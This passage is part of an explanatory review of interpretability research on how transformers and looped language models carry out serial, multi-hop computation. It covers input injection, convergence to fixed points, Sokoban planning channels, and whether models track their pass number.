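where $p$ is the precision in bits, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads. This can't explain the numbers in the table. For a model of GPT-2's size with 16-bit precision, the bound doesn't require a second layer until $k$ exceeds about 1.2 million. As with other theoretical limits on depth, it says more about very long chains than about short ones.

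With each added hop, the amount of training data needed grew much faster than the number of layers needed. In the larger version of the task, 20,000 two-hop questions were enough, but three hops required 200,000 questions and four hops required two million. The main reason is the number of possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations such as "teacher", there are 400 two-hop combinations for each person and 160,000 four-hop ones. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Training on shorter questions first also cut the four-hop requirement from two million to 100,000.

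### How serial steps fit with low average use

The layer-skipping and two-hop results conflict less than they seem to. Csordás and colleagues found little dependence among the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, but LLaMA 3 70B usually completes both hops before the late layers. When the model answered correctly, the middle answer first became readable at about layer 27 of 80 on average, and the final answer at about layer 31. Both hops can therefore fit in the first half of the network, leaving the second half to refine the prediction.

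The second half of the layers can contain a step that needs an earlier result, at least in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a closely related model. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, it apparently followed its pointer to the drink only after layer 52. The ten school maths problems might not require such a lookup. The test on future tokens would not detect it either, because the model follows the pointer at the last token of the prompt to produce the next word.

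Averages over ordinary text can hide rare circuits. Suppose one token in a thousand needs a long serial computation, and a model with too few layers has an extra loss of 2 on each of those tokens. Its average loss rises by only 0.002. If the total loss is 2.5, the typical error of Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues' fit is about 0.01, five times as large. The fit can therefore be evidence of how most of the average benefit of depth arises, but it doesn't rule out serial circuits that matter a great deal for a few tokens.

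Still, large models may not contain many undiscovered long procedures. The depth score didn't rise with the number of hops, and Yao and colleagues' results give a reason to expect short chains. To train long chains, ordinary text would have to contain an enormous variety of implicit multi-hop questions, and a model with separate weights in each layer may need a copy of a fact in every layer where it might have to look that fact up. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids both difficulties, because the model can then start again from its first layer. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they put activations from late layers back into early ones.

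## What is learned when the same layers are applied repeatedly?

Small looped networks trained on multi-step problems often learn to take a new step on each pass. Looped language models show less sign of this. In six of eight that researchers tested in 2026, the first pass already settled most of the words in the model's answers.

Looped networks provide the clearest test of the program account because every pass uses the same weights. Researchers don't first have to show that several layers perform the same operation, as they do in an ordinary network, so they can directly test whether each pass needs the previous pass's result and does something new with it. Shared weights also give a looped network more use for a step counter.

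### What one pass hands to the next

The plainest looped network feeds its output straight back into the block. Many designs also supply the encoded input $h_0$ again on every pass, which researchers call *input injection*. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a simple version that adds it to the state:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}) \quad \text{(without injection)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1} + h_0) \quad \text{(with injection)}.$$

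Without injection, the prompt enters once, and later passes have only what the state has kept of it.

To work out when such a loop settles, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, separate the update into a linear part and a remainder:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $e$ is the encoded input. If we ignore $R$, the state converges when the *spectral radius* of $A$ is below 1. This is the size of the largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which $A$ stretches or shrinks a state per pass in the direction that shrinks least.

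Suppose the state is a single number, $A$ is 0.5 and $Be$ is 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and approaches 6. Starting from 100, it also approaches 6. If another prompt makes $Be$ equal to 4, it approaches 8 instead, so the final state depends on the prompt but not on the starting point. Without the $Be$ term, the state would shrink to 0 for every prompt.

In a residual network without injection, $A$ copies the state forward, so its spectral radius is exactly 1 and any settling has to come from $R$. Blayney and colleagues found that randomly initialised 12-layer loops were all unstable without injection, while injection stabilised most designs. In three trained models to which the linear analysis applies, the spectral radius was between 0.45 and 0.52.

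### Running a network for longer than in training

If a network has learned a step that it can repeat, repeating it more times should let the network solve larger problems. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and others tested this with prefix sums, the same task as the light switch. For every position in a string of 0s and 1s, the network must output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1. They trained recurrent networks on strings of 32 digits and tested them on strings of 40 and 44. With extra passes, the networks could solve more than 90% of the longer strings, far more than ordinary networks could. Even without extra passes, they did better than ordinary networks of equal depth.

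Extra passes eventually hurt performance, though, a problem researchers call *overthinking*. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bansal and others reduced the problem in 2022 by injecting the input on every pass. Injection did not solve it in the paper's own task, which required facts stored in the weights.

A looped model's failure on extra passes may also have little to do with the procedure it learned. Many extra passes, or a change to the model, may produce states unlike any it received in training. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, gave true-or-false logic circuits to Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model trained with four passes. Its accuracy peaked at 64.2% on the fourth pass and was still 58.3% after 32 passes, compared with 50% for guessing.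 Ouro rescales its state between passes. When the researchers removed this rescaling but kept the rescaling before the output, accuracy fell to zero by the fourth pass because the model no longer gave either of the two permitted answers. Yet small models trained without the rescaling between passes did at least as well as models trained with it, and did better beyond the trained number of passes. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the loop has to be the same in use as in training.

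### A plan that grows from pass to pass

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that carries its activations over from one move to the next. They found a plan in these activations that predicts the network's actions about 50 moves ahead and causally affects them. During the first few moves of a level, the plan becomes longer and better.

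Computing before moving is therefore useful, and the network has learned to do it by "pacing": at the start of a level, it sometimes walks in cycles, which gives it extra passes before it commits to a push. Taufeeque and colleagues show that training rewards this behaviour. They also extended the network to much larger puzzles than those in training.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network stores and extends the plan. The network's activations form a stack of grids, called *channels*, each with one number per square. The researchers found that certain channels each stand for a direction. A high activation in the "right" channel at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. If the plan is to push a box right twice and then up, the "right" channel is active at the first two squares and the "up" channel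 at the third.

The weights that connect these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so activity at one square can spread to the square where the box would arrive. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and negative values mark obstacles. Each repetition depends on the previous ones because it extends the path so far. The stored values also resemble pointers, because each one gives the next square on the route. In this account, the network doesn't need a step counter, because the path itself records how far the planning has got. The researchers have reverse-engineered only part of the network, but their account of how it builds its plans is much more definite than any account of how Leela chooses chess moves.

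### One hop per pass

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) looked for individual steps in a task where every intermediate result is known. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model must name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. The intermediate nodes were never training targets.

They compared a four-layer block applied eight times with an ordinary 32-layer network, which had eight times as many weights. At the learning rate they tried first, the looped network solved the task in all five training runs and the ordinary network in none. At a lower rate, the looped network again solved it in all five runs and the ordinary network in four. Looping therefore made a solution easier to find, but the ordinary network could represent one too. On cycles of 32 nodes, both networks mostly failed. The looped network learned the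 first six hops in one of three runs, and no other run of either network got past the first hop.

The two networks also reached their answers differently. In the looped network, linear probes could read the successive nodes in order, usually a few layers apart. In an ordinary network that had learned four-hop questions, probes found none of these nodes in the first 25 layers, then found all of them between layers 26 and 30.

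Sesodia and colleagues next varied the number of passes while keeping the total at 32 layers. For questions with eight hops, the looped networks behaved as follows.

| Layers in block | Passes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per pass in two of three runs, finishing by pass 12 |
| 4 | 8 | Roughly one hop per pass, with a slow start and two hops in one later pass |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per pass, finishing on pass 4 |

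The networks fitted the walk into the number of passes they had in training, so a pass does not correspond to a fixed unit of the procedure. The two-layer block also stopped when it reached the answer, although in one run it got there without most of the intermediate nodes becoming readable.

To test whether the network uses these states, the researchers replaced the activations at the answer position with those from a run that started at another node of the same cycle. In two of three runs of the experiment, the network always gave the answer for the other starting node when the swap came after the second pass. In the third, it always did so when the swap came after the sixth. The copied state therefore determines the answer, but it may hold more than the current node. It might also contain the starting node, and after two passes the network might still have time to start again from there.

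A harder test took a state computed on one cycle and used it while the network processed a second cycle. If the state encoded only "now at node 7", the remaining passes should have followed the second cycle's links from node 7. Only one of five runs with the four-layer block gave the predicted answer, and no run with the two-layer block did. The evidence that these networks compute in successive steps is good, but most of them do not seem to keep a pointer that works unchanged on a different cycle.

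### Facts that every pass can use

Looping should help a network combine stored facts, because every pass can look up any of them. Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 invented facts. They kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training questions, which require combining two facts, then tested the network on questions that combined the held-out facts. A four-layer network run once failed completely, but the same network trained with two or more passes learned to answer. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes of the looped one, could find the intermediate answer but not use it to look up the second fact.

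Kohli and colleagues also trained networks on progressively longer questions, adding a hop only when accuracy reached 95%. A network trained with eight passes learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops, and up to 24 when given more passes at test time. This worked only for networks trained with more than four passes. Another network, trained with a varying number of passes, needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four hops but few additional steps to reach 19. They take this to mean that finding the rule was the hard part, and that the network could then apply it repeatedly.

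The network's confidence in the right answer peaked and then declined as the passes continued, and the peak was lower for longer questions. On questions longer than those in training, the network trained with a varying number of passes stopped improving after about 15 passes. A repeated procedure can therefore extend well past its training but still have a limit.

Looping also seems to favour reasoning in models trained on ordinary text. According to Kohli and colleagues, Saunshi and others reported in 2025 that looped models were better suited to reasoning than ordinary models of the same effective depth, but worse at memorising facts and predicting text. Saunshi and others also proved that, with suitable weights, a pass can simulate one step of written reasoning, though the proof doesn't show that these models learned such weights.

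### Language models that settle into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues examined four looped language models on school maths problems. Ouro-1.4B repeats all 24 of its layers and was trained with four passes. The others, Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped model, repeat only a middle block and receive the encoded prompt on every pass. Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. The states of the other three models settled quickly, while Ouro's kept drifting.

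In the settled models, the state still changes within each pass. Suppose the state entering a three-layer block has settled at P. The first layer might turn P into Q, the second Q into R, and the third R back into P. Each layer then produces the same output on every pass, but the three outputs differ. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer does too, and the attention patterns also stop changing from pass to pass.

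A few tokens instead circle through a repeating set of states or drift slowly. In Huginn, these made up about 0.02% of tokens, or 0.14% after a long introductory prompt, although the figures depend on the detection method's settings.

Most of the models also repeat the stages of an ordinary language model on every pass. One measure of these stages is how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens, which rises and falls within a pass of Ouro much as it does over the full depth of a Llama model. Parcae resembles a version of itself trained with one pass, and the converted Llama repeats the middle stages of the original. In later passes, Ouro's early layers turn the state away from a nearly finished prediction before its late layers rebuild one. Huginn matches no ordinary model that the researchers tried. They think this is because Huginn rescales the residual stream at every layer, which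 suppresses very large activations.

A network that repeats the same stages could still be running a program. Giannou and colleagues' hand-built computer repeats the same fetch, read and write stages on every pass while the contents of its memory change. A fixed point is stronger evidence against a program, because a state that has stopped changing can't be holding the results of new steps.

Stability also affects how a model behaves when it runs for more passes than it was trained on. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models with at most 16 passes and set the spectral radius directly. At 0.25, the state and the quality of the text predictions stayed steady over 128 passes, whereas at 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 passes.

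### When is the answer decided?

A model's internal state can keep changing after its top prediction has stopped changing. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded the pass after which each token's top prediction stayed the same. They studied eight models, using each model's own output layers to get its predictions after every pass.

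| Model | Prompt supplied on every pass | Tokens whose state settled | Answer tokens decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, four versions | No | 10–19% in base 1.4B, 93–96% in 2.6B | 76–89% on the first pass |
| Parcae and a converted OLMo model | Yes | 98–100% | 76–89% on the first pass |
| LoopUS, a converted Qwen model | No | Nearly all | 33% on the first pass, 96% by the second |
| Huginn | Yes | 98–100% | 33% on the first pass, 90% only by pass 8 to 11 |

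Olszowiec and colleagues counted a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones, a looser standard than requiring it to reach a fixed point.

In Ouro, Parcae and the OLMo model, 73% to 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the leading word was decided. Most of that change strengthened the existing choice, as would be expected from refinement. Harder maths problems made almost no difference to how often the leading word changed or how many states settled. Huginn was a partial exception, since its leading word changed more often when the numbers in a sum had more digits.

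These figures don't rule out serial computation. One pass through Ouro has 24 or 48 layers, which is enough for a two-hop lookup. With a single pass, Huginn has only eight layers, counting those outside the loop, so it may need several passes to do as much. The number of layers per pass can't be the whole explanation, because LoopUS has 28 layers and still usually needed a second pass. Averages over tokens can also hide the few that need more steps, and a model that writes out its working has already divided a hard problem into words that are each easier to produce.

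The present evidence on Huginn fits gradual improvement better than a hidden chain of thought, in which each pass would work out the next intermediate result. Lu and others looked for such a chain in 2025 by decoding Huginn's states with the logit lens and with its own final layers. Olszowiec and colleagues report that the decoded words oscillated, depended on which layer they came from, and showed no clear chain. Sesodia and colleagues point out that the logit lens also missed most of the steps that probes could find in their own networks. Another explanation they offer is that Huginn trained with a randomly chosen number of passes, which did less to tie a particular step to each pass, and that ordinary text rarely has one correct intermediate answer per pass. A search with probes could still change the conclusion about Huginn.

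### Can a program settle?

Convergence suits refinement, as in the square-root method, but a program that follows pointers has to keep different intermediate results apart. If every pass halved the distance between any two states, a difference of 1 would shrink to 1/256 after eight passes, and "now at cell 4" would become almost indistinguishable from "now at cell 7". (A spectral radius of 0.5 doesn't imply this on its own, because the non-linear part of the update can keep the states apart.)

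A program can nevertheless reach a fixed point when it halts, as Giannou and colleagues' hand-built computer does. In the earlier table of cells, a walk of three hops from cell 1 leads to cells 4, 7 and 2. If the state contains both the current cell and the number of hops left, it changes like this:

$$(1, 3) \to (4, 2) \to (7, 1) \to (2, 0) \to (2, 0) \to \cdots$$

The counter must change on every pass until it reaches zero, and after that nothing changes. So a settled state after 128 passes doesn't show that the first ten were refinement. A better sign of a program is that problems with more steps take longer to finish. In Kohli and colleagues' networks, longer chains did use more passes when a rule stopped each run once the prediction was both stable and confident. The eight language models showed little such effect on harder maths problems, although difficulty there is only a rough guide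 to the number of steps.

A network's movement toward a fixed point may also help it solve the task. In looped networks that solve puzzles, Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found states that oscillate around the solution as they approach it. Suppose each pass multiplies one part of the error by −0.9 and the rest by 0.5. After 20 passes, the first part is still 12% of its original size, while the rest has almost vanished, so the oscillation delays settling. In one of the puzzle-solving networks, removing the oscillating part close to the solution made the state settle sooner without changing the answer, but suppressing it before the answer was stable made the network worse at the task.

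Other researchers define a model's answer as a fixed point, an output that further passes no longer change. In the Attractor Models of *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), an ordinary transformer proposes an output, and a smaller looped module refines it until it stops changing. With 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, such a model solved 91.4% of a set of hard Sudokus and 93.1% of a set of hard mazes. During training, the transformer's first proposal moved closer to the fixed point, until the researchers could leave out the refinement at test time with little loss. The loop had helped train the transformer, but the answer no longer depended on its passes.

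### Does any model track its pass number?

None of these studies reports a model that works out its pass number unaided, but some designers supply it. Sesodia and colleagues add a learned code for the current pass to the activations, so their networks could in principle compare the pass number with the number of hops in the question. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) tested models with and without such a code. Accuracy on problems unlike the training examples kept improving with more loops in both cases, up to about 36 loops in the version with the code, so the code was not the source of the improvement.

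Kohli and colleagues' networks receive no pass number and may not need one. In two-hop questions, the logit lens showed the middle answer at the token for the first relation and the final answer at the token for the second. If longer chains work in the same way, the tokens that already hold an answer show how far the network has got.

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a typical design in which only the state carries information from one pass to the next. If such a network counted its passes, it would have to store the count in the state. Once the model settles, so that the states after passes 50 and 51 are the same, for example, the state can no longer record the pass number.

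The closest thing to a pass counter is a small change in attention that Olszowiec and colleagues found in Ouro and LoopUS. The heads keep their roles throughout the loop, but their attention shifts slightly from pass to pass, in nearly the same way for every prompt, which is the pattern a pass counter would produce. However, the size of the shift also closely follows how much the state changes on each pass, so the shift could be a by-product of that change. The researchers did not alter the shift to test whether later passes depend on it.
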